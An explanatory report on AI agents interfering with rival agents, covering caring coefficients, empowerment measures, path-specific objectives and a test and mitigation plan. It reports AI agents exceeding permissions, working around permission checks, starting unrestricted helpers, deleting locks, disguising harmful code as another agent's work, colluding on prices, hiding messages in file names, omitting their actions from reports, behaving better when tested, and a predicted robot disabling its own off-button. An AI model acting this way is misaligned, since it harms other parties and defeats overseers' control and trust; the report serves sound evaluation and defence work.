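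The no-worse-than-before version resembles a side-effect penalty, but it doesn't rule out harm. The robot may take something from Ben and make it up to him in another way, or its own gain may outweigh his loss. This version also uses the starting-state baseline, which led the agent in Sushi to take the food. If others acted while the agent was working, something similar could happen here. A diner's V falls after eating because there is no meal left to come, and the agent could avoid that fall by delaying the meal. The assumption that nobody else acts until the agent has finished excludes this case.

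When everyone acts at once, the method counts rewards as they arrive. On each step the agent receives

α₁r₁ + Σ αᵢE[rᵢ],

where E[rᵢ] is the reward that it expects agent i to have received on that step. The diner's meal now counts in the agent's favour at the moment of eating. The others follow fixed policies, so they do not learn to respond to the agent.

### One key for two agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in Craft-World, a small grid inspired by Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. An agent loses a point for every step it takes. When the agents took turns and α₂ was 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not finish. With a positive α₂, the first agent returned the key on its way out. At higher values, it also carried extra wood to the factory, which lost it 12 points, and left the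 key near the door where the second agent would come in. The agents' combined reward was highest at intermediate values of α₂.

In a second experiment, both agents worked at the same time:

| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 point worse off and the second 90 points better off, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first another 8 points worse off and the second 8 points better off.

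Walking out with the key is closer to an accident than a strategy, because the agent gains from saving a step, not from the other agent's failure. Using the key first is a better test of useful interference, since only one agent can hold it and going first makes the other wait. The coefficient treats both cases the same because it compares a gain with a loss, regardless of the reason.

### The coefficient needed to protect a rival

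In the ten-goal example, removing a rival brought the agent 0.4 in extra task reward, and the penalty weight needed to deter it depended on how many of the agent's own goals changed. Suppose the removal costs the rival 1.0. With a caring coefficient α for the rival and a coefficient of 1 for itself, the agent's net gain is

0.4 − α × 1.0.

In this case, any coefficient above 0.4 deters the interference, regardless of how it affects the agent's own options. In general, the coefficient must exceed the agent's gain divided by the rival's loss.

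That loss, however, is the agent's estimate:

| What the agent believes | Estimated loss | Coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will lose 1.0 | 1.0 | Above 0.4 |
| The rival will lose half as much | 0.5 | Above 0.8 |
| There is a 30 percent chance that anyone will lose 1.0 | 0.3 | Above 1.33 |
| Nobody will lose anything | 0 | No coefficient is enough |

For the method to work, the agent must know that the rival exists, what the rival values and how the agent's action will change what the rival gets. It must also measure its own gain and the rival's loss on a comparable scale. If the designer records the agent's gain in minutes and the rival's loss in hours, the coefficient will be wrong by a factor of 60. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing as ways to obtain a realistic set of value functions, but give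 no further detail.

A designer who is unsure of the estimates might choose a very high coefficient, but one of the method's own examples shows the danger. Three agents are walking to the same exit, and each loses a point per step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the gardener, the first agent takes the short path, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, the gardener's loss counts as 200 points, so the first agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, even though the fence saves the gardener only 20 points and forces the third agent to go around as well.

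The basic version can also discourage an agent from finishing, because the effect on others enters its reward only on the last step. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if the agent loses reward on every step, there is no discounting, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. They also warn that somebody could deliberately set a coefficient that makes an agent harm others, as a negative one would.

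### People who want different things

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to groups of people with different values. Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen. The robot should clean up after cooking, leave some milk if others will want it, and keep allergens away from food that an allergic student may eat. The designer can give each person or group its own coefficient, and a group whose members disagree can vote on a shared value function.

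The designer can also base the agent's reward on whoever is worst off. This rule does little to protect a successful rival. If one student can expect a return of 20 and another 10, the agent could reduce the first student's return to as low as 10 without losing any reward, because the lowest return would still be 10. Alamdari and colleagues mention an alternative that gives larger coefficients to people with poorer prospects. Everyone still counts under this alternative as long as no coefficient is zero.

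Another version counts the tasks that others could still start. For example, a student can start baking only if the oven is free. The designer needs a list of tasks and their probabilities, but doesn't have to estimate what each task is worth. The coefficient sets how much task reward the agent will give up to keep a task available. But a task that somebody can still start counts in full even if it now takes twice as long, so this version would not count a delay like the one caused by the warehouse robot's fire door. Adding the value of each task would correct this, but the designer would again have to estimate those values. The 2024 paper explains these options and reports no new experiments with them.

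### Taking the other agent's place

An agent that doesn't know what others value could assume that they value what it does. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built such an agent on the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. The agent learns the value of situations for itself in the usual way. It then constructs an imaginary situation in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses its own estimates to judge how good that would be. A second network learns to predict the mixture

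β × (value to the agent) + (1 − β) × (value in the other's place),

and the agent chooses the action with the highest prediction. The number β is its selfishness. A selfishness of 0.5 weighs both sides equally, like a caring coefficient of 1. To deter a gain of 0.4 that costs the other agent 1.0, β must be below about 0.71, assuming the agent has estimated the other's loss correctly.

In one of the two experiments, a robot can benefit from harming another agent. The robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random, and the robot earns a point for every step it keeps working, up to 500. When they collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat leaves the room, and the robot is then safe because the cat is the only danger. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without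 harming the cat. They had learned that a collision was bad for them, and they applied the same estimate to the cat's position.

In the other experiment, a robot and a person collect nine batteries. The first battery each one picks up is worth 1.0, the second 0.9, and so on, so a robot that already has five would gain 0.5 from a sixth, while a person with none would gain 1.0 from a first. The split was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the person. The robot can harm the person only by taking batteries, so a method that counts another agent's reward can restrain exploitation as well as interference.

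The method of putting oneself in the other agent's place fails when the two agents want different things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may like being plugged into a wall socket, but a cat does not. Two parcel robots could judge each other's losses quite well, but a parcel robot that put itself in a technician's place would conclude that the technician wanted to deliver parcels. The experiments also relied on hand-written code to swap the two positions, even when the robot could not see the cat, and the method considers only one other agent at a time.

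### Keeping other people able to act

Another approach avoids guessing what people want by protecting their ability to pursue many goals. Turner suggested a standard called non-obstruction. An agent meets it if a person is at least as able to achieve each of a wide range of goals with the agent on as with it off. *Human Control* (2023) formalises this standard and settles a conjecture by Turner and Michael Dennis about when an agent meets it. Under certain conditions, an agent meets the standard if and only if it shuts down when told to (obedience) and the person tells it to whenever shutdown would be better (vigilance). One condition is that changes in what the person wants do not make the person less vigilant.

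If non-obstruction covered a rival, it would forbid the agent to lock the rival out, however much the agent gained. But it would also forbid much else, such as buying the user the last ticket for a train, because that makes a goal unattainable for the next person in the queue. The standard also allows no trade-offs between goals, so the agent would have to refuse an action that slightly hindered one of a person's goals and greatly helped ten others. Allowing a small loss on each goal would relax this restriction. Non-obstruction is better suited to an agent's own user, who can switch it off, than to rivals who cannot.

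Empowerment measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next, and some designers use it as a goal for assistants. Suppose a person in a corridor chooses at random among four doors to different rooms. The choice determines which of four equally likely rooms the person ends up in, which is 2 bits of information. If an assistant locks two of the doors, two of the choices leave the person in the corridor, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If it locks all four, empowerment is 0. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant, which learns to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the programmer.

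*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, a retitled version of their paper on empowerment) measures how often helping one person takes power from somebody else. Each of its 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

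| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Freezing stopped the bystander for three steps. Assistants that helped with the user's goal repeatedly froze bystanders who tried to move near the user, disabling them in order to help with the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise to eliminate. By contrast, the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so there was less reason to freeze the bystander.

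Only some of these cases are interference. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so failing to help counts as a loss in the comparison. In other cases, the assistant plainly blocked the bystander. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

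Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, using another set of 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Counting both people raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. Summing the two is equivalent to a caring coefficient of 1, measured in bits of empowerment instead of reward. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer to whose empowerment should count for more. Even with a good coefficient, measuring empowerment can miss a loss that matters, such as when a shopkeeper loses every customer to a competitor but can still open any door and set any price.

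Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, limit how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. A person who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has a power of log₂k bits, and the total for a population is

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people, I is each person's power, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, meaning a choice between two goals. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If an agent takes away one person's choice, that person's term rises from ½ to 1. However many options the other person gains, the other term stays above zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and the total falls.

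The protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5. Taking one person's last choice while giving each of the other two five goals instead of two changes it to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is an improvement under the formula. The designer would need a ξ of about 10 to ensure that no gains to a thousand other people could justify taking one person's last choice.

Heitzig and Potham's robot has no task of its own to advance by interfering, but it may still interfere for the sake of people's power. They predict that it would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect that it might mislead people about each other's behaviour if the truth made their goals harder to reach, and that it would be reluctant to give people the means to harm others. Only the prediction about the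 button comes from a mathematical model. The other two are hypotheses that were not analysed formally. In the one experiment, reported in the earlier paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs. Only one person was present, so the robot never had to weigh one person's power against another's. The measure counts only human power, so it protects a rival robot only insofar as people depend on that robot.

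### Removing the reason to interfere

Caring coefficients give the agent a reason not to interfere, but they leave its original reason to interfere in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that removes the original reason. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that the agent must not use it as a means to an end. The agent then evaluates each action by the reward it would get if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, so it has nothing to gain from changing that part.

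In the first test, an agent can gain by interfering with a person. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so long that the ice cream is worth only 1. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can push the person into a river and collect 10, and an ordinary agent does so. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates the push as if the person were still standing on the path. In that evaluation, the short path is blocked and earns 0, so the agent takes the long one. It would do so even if the short path offered 10,000, whereas a caring coefficient large enough to prevent the push for a reward of 10 might be too small to prevent it for 10,000.

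The agent can still respond to changes that it didn't seek. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. In tests where the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an incentive does not prevent accidents. In a simulated recommendation system, they marked users' preferences as delicate, so the system had no incentive to make people's tastes more predictable. This slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but preferences still drifted because users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore nearly the reverse of a side-effect penalty, which can easily discourage accidents but may be too weak when the agent gains from interfering.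 Marking a fire crew's progress as delicate would not have moved the stalled taxis in San Francisco, since they gained nothing from blocking the crew.

In the warehouse, the designer could mark the other robot's movements as delicate. The first robot would then evaluate shutting the fire door as if the other robot still reached the lift on time, so it would count no extra parcels from the delay. This calculation requires a model of what causes what. Outside a simulation, Farquhar and colleagues can generally only approximate the result. The method also removes harmless reasons to influence others. If a person's position is delicate, the agent gains nothing by asking the person to step aside, because it evaluates the request as if the person had stayed put. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

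### When interference is acceptable

A designer has to decide which harms to other agents an agent should avoid. The designer could forbid it from ever disabling, blocking or displacing another agent, or could allow this whenever the benefits to everyone outweigh the losses.

The first argument for a rule is that an agent that stands to gain from a lockout, as those on Anthropic's shared server did, is a poor judge of whether the lockout is justified. A rule also doesn't require an estimate of the rival's loss. Engineers can enforce much of it through permissions, and other agents can rely on it when they plan.

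The argument for weighing is that a victim cares more about the size of a loss than about how it was caused. A strict rule against interference would forbid a robot from delaying a colleague for one second but allow it to use up a spare part that the colleague needed all day. The rule also depends on distinctions that may be hard to draw, such as whether a robot in a charging bay is using the bay or blocking it. And it would forbid interference even when nothing else could prevent a much worse outcome.

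For example, a shop agent might win a customer from a competitor that charges 20 for a product that costs it 10. The agent can supply the same product at a cost of 8 and charges 17, so it makes a profit of 9, the customer saves 3, and the competitor loses a profit of 10. The rule allows this, because serving a customer counts as depriving and leaves the competitor free to make a better offer. Weighing also allows it if everyone counts equally, since 9 + 3 − 10 = 2. But if the designer gives the competitor a coefficient of 1 and forgets the customer, the agent loses by making the sale, since 9 − 10 = −1. Two sellers that each gave full weight to the other's profit, and none to customers, would set prices as if they were one company, which can lead to the same high prices as a cartel without any agreement.

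The agent could also win the customer by taking down the competitor's website. The rule forbids this, while a caring coefficient may or may not be large enough to prevent it. A path-specific method can separate this strategy from competing on price if the designer treats only the working of the website as delicate. The agent can then offer a better price but has no reason to attack the site. If the competitor's sales are delicate instead, the agent gains nothing by winning customers with a better price.

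A strict rule against disabling other agents does worst when an agent has to stop an attacker. Suppose a program is deleting a hospital's records, and an agent could stop it by revoking its password. The rule forbids this, so the records are lost. Weighing the two sides' losses permits it if the hospital's loss counts as 100 and the attacker's as 1, but wrongly forbids it if the attacker values the attack at 150. The designer can set the attacker's coefficient to zero, but that requires a judgement about who is in the wrong, which adding up gains and losses cannot supply.

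A rule with an exception for defence would handle the hospital case, but agents may misjudge who is attacking. The agents on the shared server mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction, so an exception that let each agent decide what counted as defence would have permitted many of the lockouts. A narrower exception could cover only serious harm already under way, allow only steps that a person can undo, and require the agent to report at once. Under that exception, the agent could pause the suspicious program's access but not delete the program.

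Punishing overuse is a harder case, because removing rivals can protect a shared stock. Suppose ten agents share a store of parts and one takes far more than its share. Suspending it for a day costs it 10 and leaves each of the other nine better off by 3, a net benefit of 17. A method that weighs harm against benefit therefore favours the suspension, even though a strict rule against harming other agents forbids it. But if each of the nine made the same calculation separately and imposed its own one-day suspension, the offender could lose 90 while the others still gained only 27 in total. An agent that profits from a rival's absence also has a reason to see overuse where there is none.

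These last two cases suggest that people should weigh the harms in advance and set a rule for agents to follow. The store's operator can set a quota, decide the penalty for exceeding it, and give one accountable party the power to impose that penalty. The other agents then need permission to report overuse but not to suspend anyone. Such a rule would not prevent exploitation where the operator had set no quota, so caring coefficients that include customers and other third parties would still be useful there. Where nobody has authority over all the agents, as on the open internet, no operator can set the quota, and an agent that follows the rule may lose to one that does not.

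## Testing for interference and changing the conditions that reward it

An operator with authority over several agents can test whether they interfere with each other before letting them share a workplace, and then change the workplace so that interference is harder or brings no gain. Neither step relies on an agent's estimate of how much its rival loses, which was the weak point of caring coefficients.

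### A test procedure

The experimenter first gives a rival its own task in the same environment, with both tasks requiring the same resource. Because a faulty task could look like a conflict, the experimenter checks that the agent can do its task while the resource is free, has trouble while the rival holds it, and succeeds again once the rival releases it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) made these checks in *ClashBench* for 268 conflicts between a new job for an AI agent and work already under way in the same environment, keeping the task unchanged across the checks.

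The next step is to make interference possible and rewarding. The agent needs commands or tools that can affect the rival. To check that interference increases reward, the experimenter can write one simple program that always interferes and another that always waits, and compare their rewards. A separate run in which the agent is told to interfere shows whether it can. The agent should also have a slower, harmless way to finish its task. Otherwise the test measures whether it will abandon the task to avoid interfering, which is a stricter requirement than accepting a delay.

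The experimenter then varies how scarce the resource is and how much reward the agent gives up to interfere, including at least one setting where interfering raises the agent's total reward and one where it doesn't. If the agent interferes only where doing so raises its total reward, the interference is probably a means of doing the task.

The experimenter must record the rival's return as well as the agent's. Xie and colleagues graded the new job and the existing work separately, so an agent that completed its job by killing its neighbour's program passed on the first and failed on the second. The records should be kept where the agents can't access them. On the shared server, Anthropic found agents disguising harmful code as another agent's work, so a tester who relied on file names would have blamed that other agent.

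Finally, the experimenter repeats the test with the agent present but idle, to measure what the rival earns when undisturbed. The experimenter then uses the replay from the three-run test to distinguish interference from exploitation.

A test can detect interference only if it includes a rival and conditions that reward interfering with that rival. A warehouse robot working alone has no one to shut the fire door on. A tester who saw Gathering only with plentiful apples would have concluded that the training method produces peaceful agents.

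The test should also use the software that will run the agent in practice. Xie and colleagues gave the same models the same conflicts through two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenCode. The average rates of deliberate interference differed by only 1.5 percentage points, but the model's decision differed between the tools in 17.9 percent of the paired cases. In one case, the model refused to stop the existing program without permission when it ran in Claude Code, but stopped it when it ran in OpenCode.

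### What existing test suites cover

Melting Pot is the best-known suite for testing groups of learning agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with more than 80 scenarios, each of which places the agents under test among unfamiliar players that the researchers trained beforehand. Some of its games allow blocking, including one in which a single player can defend a room full of apples. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 250 scenarios. The expanded suite includes a berry-growing game with a beam that freezes a player on the first hit and can remove the player on the second.

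The suite's main score, however, is the average return of the agents under test and excludes the returns of the unfamiliar players, so an agent that raises its own return by removing those players scores better. Agapiou and colleagues propose the other players' returns as a secondary measure because they may reveal side effects. A tester looking for interference should treat that measure as essential. Melting Pot also leaves out language, so it cannot test whether an agent harms a rival by what it tells others.

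*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a successor built for language models, has five agents harvest an orchard or clean a river under rules they must discover. It measures how long the apples last, who does the cleaning and how equally rewards are distributed. These measures capture exploitation and free-riding, but not lockouts. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) also evaluates language models whose interests partly conflict.

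ClashBench covers disabling and displacing most directly. Its agents can kill a program, overwrite a file or cancel a meeting to get the room. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent finished its job and the existing work failed its health check. The lowest rate for any combination of model and coding tool was 25.2 percent, with Claude Sonnet 5. But the existing work usually belongs to an ordinary program, which can't retaliate, negotiate or learn. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these rates don't measure how often such harm happens in practice.

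Other suites test related skills. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 600 tasks in which other agents' reports contradict the evidence. *ConflictBench* (2026) has 150 interactive scenarios in which an agent's goals conflict with human interests.

Developers' own reports contain little about how models treat rivals. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. In those tests, Anthropic had several instances of the model collaborate on one task, with no rival present. On programming tasks, each instance worked in its own copy of the code. Harm through a third party, such as persuading an administrator to suspend a competitor, is what these evaluations cover least.

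### How many episodes are enough

An agent that interferes with probability p in each episode has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n episodes without interfering. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95 percent confidence is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. With 120 clean episodes, it is about 2.5 percent. (A two-sided interval, which divides the 5 percent between both ends, gives 3.0 percent.)

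| Clean episodes | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. If the 120 episodes are 12 scenarios run ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the experimenter has only 12 observations. The interference rate across similar scenarios could then still be 22 percent. Contact between runs also breaks independence. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs.

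Missed cases weaken the result further. If the grader detects only 80 percent of interference, finding none in 120 episodes is still consistent with an interference rate of 3.1 percent.

### Agents that recognise a test and rivals that adapt

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If it recognises the test in 72 of 120 episodes, only the other 48 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Even if it interferes in none of those 48, its ordinary rate of interference could still be as high as about 6 percent. If it always recognises the test, a clean result provides no evidence of how it behaves at other times, and running more episodes of the same kind doesn't help.

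Xie and colleagues hid the scripts that created each conflict, and all the grading information, from the agent. Realistic tasks also make a test harder to recognize. Comparing episodes in which the agent mentions a test with those in which it does not can also help, although an agent may suspect a test without writing so. A capable agent might also deliberately misbehave only rarely. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 included a section on intentionally taking actions very rarely. An agent that interfered on average once in a thousand episodes would have an 89 percent chance of completing a 120-episode test without interfering.

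The rival's behaviour matters just as much. In the orchard game, Guo and colleagues found that five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the trees productive for much longer than teams of other models, because they waited for apples to regrow. When one copy played with four other models, it soon concluded that restraint only left apples for the others. It stopped waiting, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as the teams that had waited less. In the river game, by contrast, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after others stopped, though this left it much worse off. These results come from only three sampled worlds per game, but they show why a model's restraint with copies of itself is poor evidence that it will show restraint with other models.

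The experimenter should use several rivals, including one that never responds, one that fights back and one that learns over repeated meetings. A rival that never responds makes interference look less harmful to the interfering agent than it would be against a rival that retaliates. A rival that fights back may provoke attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

### Separate permissions

The most direct change is to give each agent its own account, which can stop, edit or delete only its own work. This prevents disabling, and displacement by overwriting, however much the agent would gain from them. It does not prevent depriving. *ToolSched* (2026) points out that agents in separate containers (walled-off environments on one machine) still compete for that machine's limited resources. By default, an agent in one container doesn't know that the others exist, so it may slow them down without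 being able to notice.

Instructions are a weak substitute for changing the conditions that reward interference. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that work's expense fell by only 5.9 percentage points, to 38.2 percent. A sentence authorising the agent to stop local programs raised the share by 6.1 points. Xie and colleagues recommend restricting agents' privileges but tested only instructions, so they did not measure how much restrictions would help.

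The operator must also enforce permissions outside the agent. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored, but an agent that can start an unrestricted helper is not effectively restricted itself. Permissions also don't stop an agent from interfering through a third party.

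### Quotas and fair queues

A quota restricts depriving by limiting how much an agent can take. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a system that limits a research project's total computing, how much it can hold at once, which kinds of machine it can use and how long each job can run. The system checks these limits itself instead of relying on the agent to follow a budget in its prompt.

Fixed quotas waste capacity when an agent is idle. A fair queue avoids this by serving the waiting agents in turn. Suppose one agent submits a thousand one-minute jobs just before another submits one. The second agent waits 1,000 minutes if the server runs jobs in order of arrival, but only about one minute if the server alternates between the two agents. But an agent that starts 99 helpers, each with its own place in the rotation, makes the other agent wait 99 minutes, so the queue should give all helpers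 with the same owner a single shared place. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes slowdown as an established measure of interference in network queues, and finds that existing systems do not measure it for agents across all the places where their requests compete.

The evidence that agents need such limits is better than the evidence on how well the limits work. *HiveMind* (2026) reports a test of 11 uncoordinated agents in which three failed from connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens of work. The other eight avoided this because their requests happened to be staggered. HiveMind's scheduler controls when requests go out, so the staggering no longer depends on chance. A limit on requests per agent would have directly stopped the flood in Anthropic's jammed queue, but Anthropic did not test one.

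Neither quotas nor fair queues stop an agent from disabling a rival. Locks, which give one agent temporary sole use of a resource, can add a new way to block others. Lai and colleagues found that the best models failed more than 58 percent of the closing actions in their tasks and often did not release shared locks. Making locks expire limits the damage, but locks work only if agents cannot remove them. In one ClashBench run, an agent found a file marking a code repository as in use, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted it.

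### More of the scarce resource

Extra supply can remove the reason for deliberate blocking, as plentiful apples did in Gathering, and it also keeps agents from harming others by depriving them of a resource. Results from ClashBench offer indirect support. Agents interfered deliberately in 27.3 percent of runs where sharing only slowed their work, but in 84.0 percent of runs where they needed a name, address or place that only one task could hold. The two groups of runs differ in other ways, so scarcity may not explain the whole gap.

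More supply can't help when agents are competing for something unique. Three agents, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, would still conflict on a server ten times as large. More supply also does little to prevent accidental conflicts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 copies of a model chose the same name for their branch of a project, although there was no shortage of names. Assigning each agent a distinct prefix would have prevented the clash with very little effort.

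### A channel for agents to communicate

Agents that can tell each other what they are using can avoid blocking each other by accident and can agree to take turns. On the shared server, agents that reached a truce often did so by leaving notes in files and in the code's history. Anthropic suggests a central forum to fix jams like the one in its queue, but warns that whether this works depends on the agents' motivations and instructions. In another Anthropic experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

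Letting agents talk to each other does not ensure that they keep their agreements. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces in the vending machine simulation. Agreements can also be bad for those outside them. Sellers in Anthropic's pricing game colluded through a private channel, and when they had no direct channel, they colluded by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board. In other business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8, and suggests that Fable 5 colluded more because it interacted more. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time.

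Removing a channel may also fail because agents find another. Anderson describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used file names as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again.

An operator could instead provide a public, recorded channel in which agents fill in fixed fields, such as what they are using and until when. This is enough for agents to take turns, and it leaves them less room to fix prices or plan an attack. However, an agent could still read when a rival needs a database and seize it just beforehand.

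### A duty to stop and ask

A duty to ask a person before harming another agent's work could apply to every route, provided the agent notices the harm. In ClashBench, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs. They still interfered deliberately in 68.5 percent of those runs, compared with 36.1 percent of the rest. When an agent reported the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6 percent of runs and stopped to let the user decide in only 19.4 percent.

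Agents' reports of what they did are also unreliable. In 31.9 percent of audited runs where an agent deliberately and successfully took over a resource, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done. The instruction to avoid affecting existing work made agents only 4.9 percentage points more likely to leave the decision to the user. Xie and colleagues did not test an explicit order to stop and ask, which might work better.

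A stronger version makes the harmful command wait for approval. The request must go to somebody responsible for both parties, because the agent's own user may approve the loss of a stranger's work. The operator must also decide what happens when nobody answers. In *Scientist World*, a job continues if the agent reviewing it does not respond in time, so that a missing answer doesn't tie up the computers. A request to shut down somebody else's job should be denied if nobody answers. Approval still cannot prevent harm that nobody notices, such as a slowdown made up of thousands of ordinary requests. Too many requests for approval would also overload the person answering them, as the stalled taxis overloaded Waymo's staff.

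### A plan for two coding agents

Suppose a company wants two coding agents to work on separate projects on one server. Each has a list of small repairs to finish in two hours. To check a repair, an agent needs a test database that only one can use at a time. At first, both have the broad permissions the company would normally give them.

The company first runs two scripted programs, one that waits its turn for the database and one that forces its rival off it. If the second program doesn't finish more repairs than the first, interference gives no advantage, and the company must change the set-up before testing anything. The company also confirms that the agent can finish repairs alone and can take over the database when told to.

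The company then runs 120 sessions in each of three settings: one database that an agent can seize instantly, one that takes ten minutes to restart after a seizure, and two databases. The rival is sometimes a copy of the agent and sometimes a different model. A recorder outside the server logs each agent's finished repairs, waiting times, stopped programs, changed permissions and failed attempts. The company compares this log with what the agent tells its user.

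The rival's return needs two reference points, because even a considerate agent takes some of the database's time. With one database, the results might be:

| What shares the server with the rival | Repairs the rival finishes |
|---|---|
| The agent, idle | 18 |
| A script that waits its turn | 13 |
| The agent, active | 9 |

Here the rival loses 9 repairs in all. It would lose 5 of them even if the agent shared the database fairly, so the agent's conduct accounts for the other 4. The log shows whether the agent caused those 4 losses by locking the rival out or by occupying the database for too long.

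The company changes permissions first, because a lockout can keep the rival from working for the rest of the session, and the server can prevent lockouts without relying on the agent's judgement. It then adds a fair queue, with a lock on the database that expires unless a job is still running. If waits remain long, it adds a second database. Next, it adds a public record of who is using what, and then a rule that any command affecting the other agent's work needs approval from the person in charge of the server. The company repeats the 120 sessions after each change to learn which change helped.

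Whoever runs the test should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. With all the changes in place, the set-up fails if the agent even once stops the rival, locks it out or overwrites its work without approval, or hides an attempt to do so. Even one case in 120 sessions would mean the true rate could be as high as 3.9 percent. The set-up also fails if the rival averages over one repair fewer per session alongside the agent than alongside the script that waits its turn. If results typically vary by three repairs from session to session, 120 sessions with the agent and 120 with the script would measure that difference to within about 0.8 repairs. Finally, the set-up is impractical, and also fails, if the agent asks so many questions that it finishes far fewer repairs than the script.

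If the agent keeps trying to seize the database and the server blocks it every time, only the server has passed the test, and the company should not move that agent to a machine with weaker permissions. Even after a clean result, the incident rate could still be 2.5 percent, or one incident a day on a server that hosts 40 sessions a day, so the company should keep the recorder running once real work begins.
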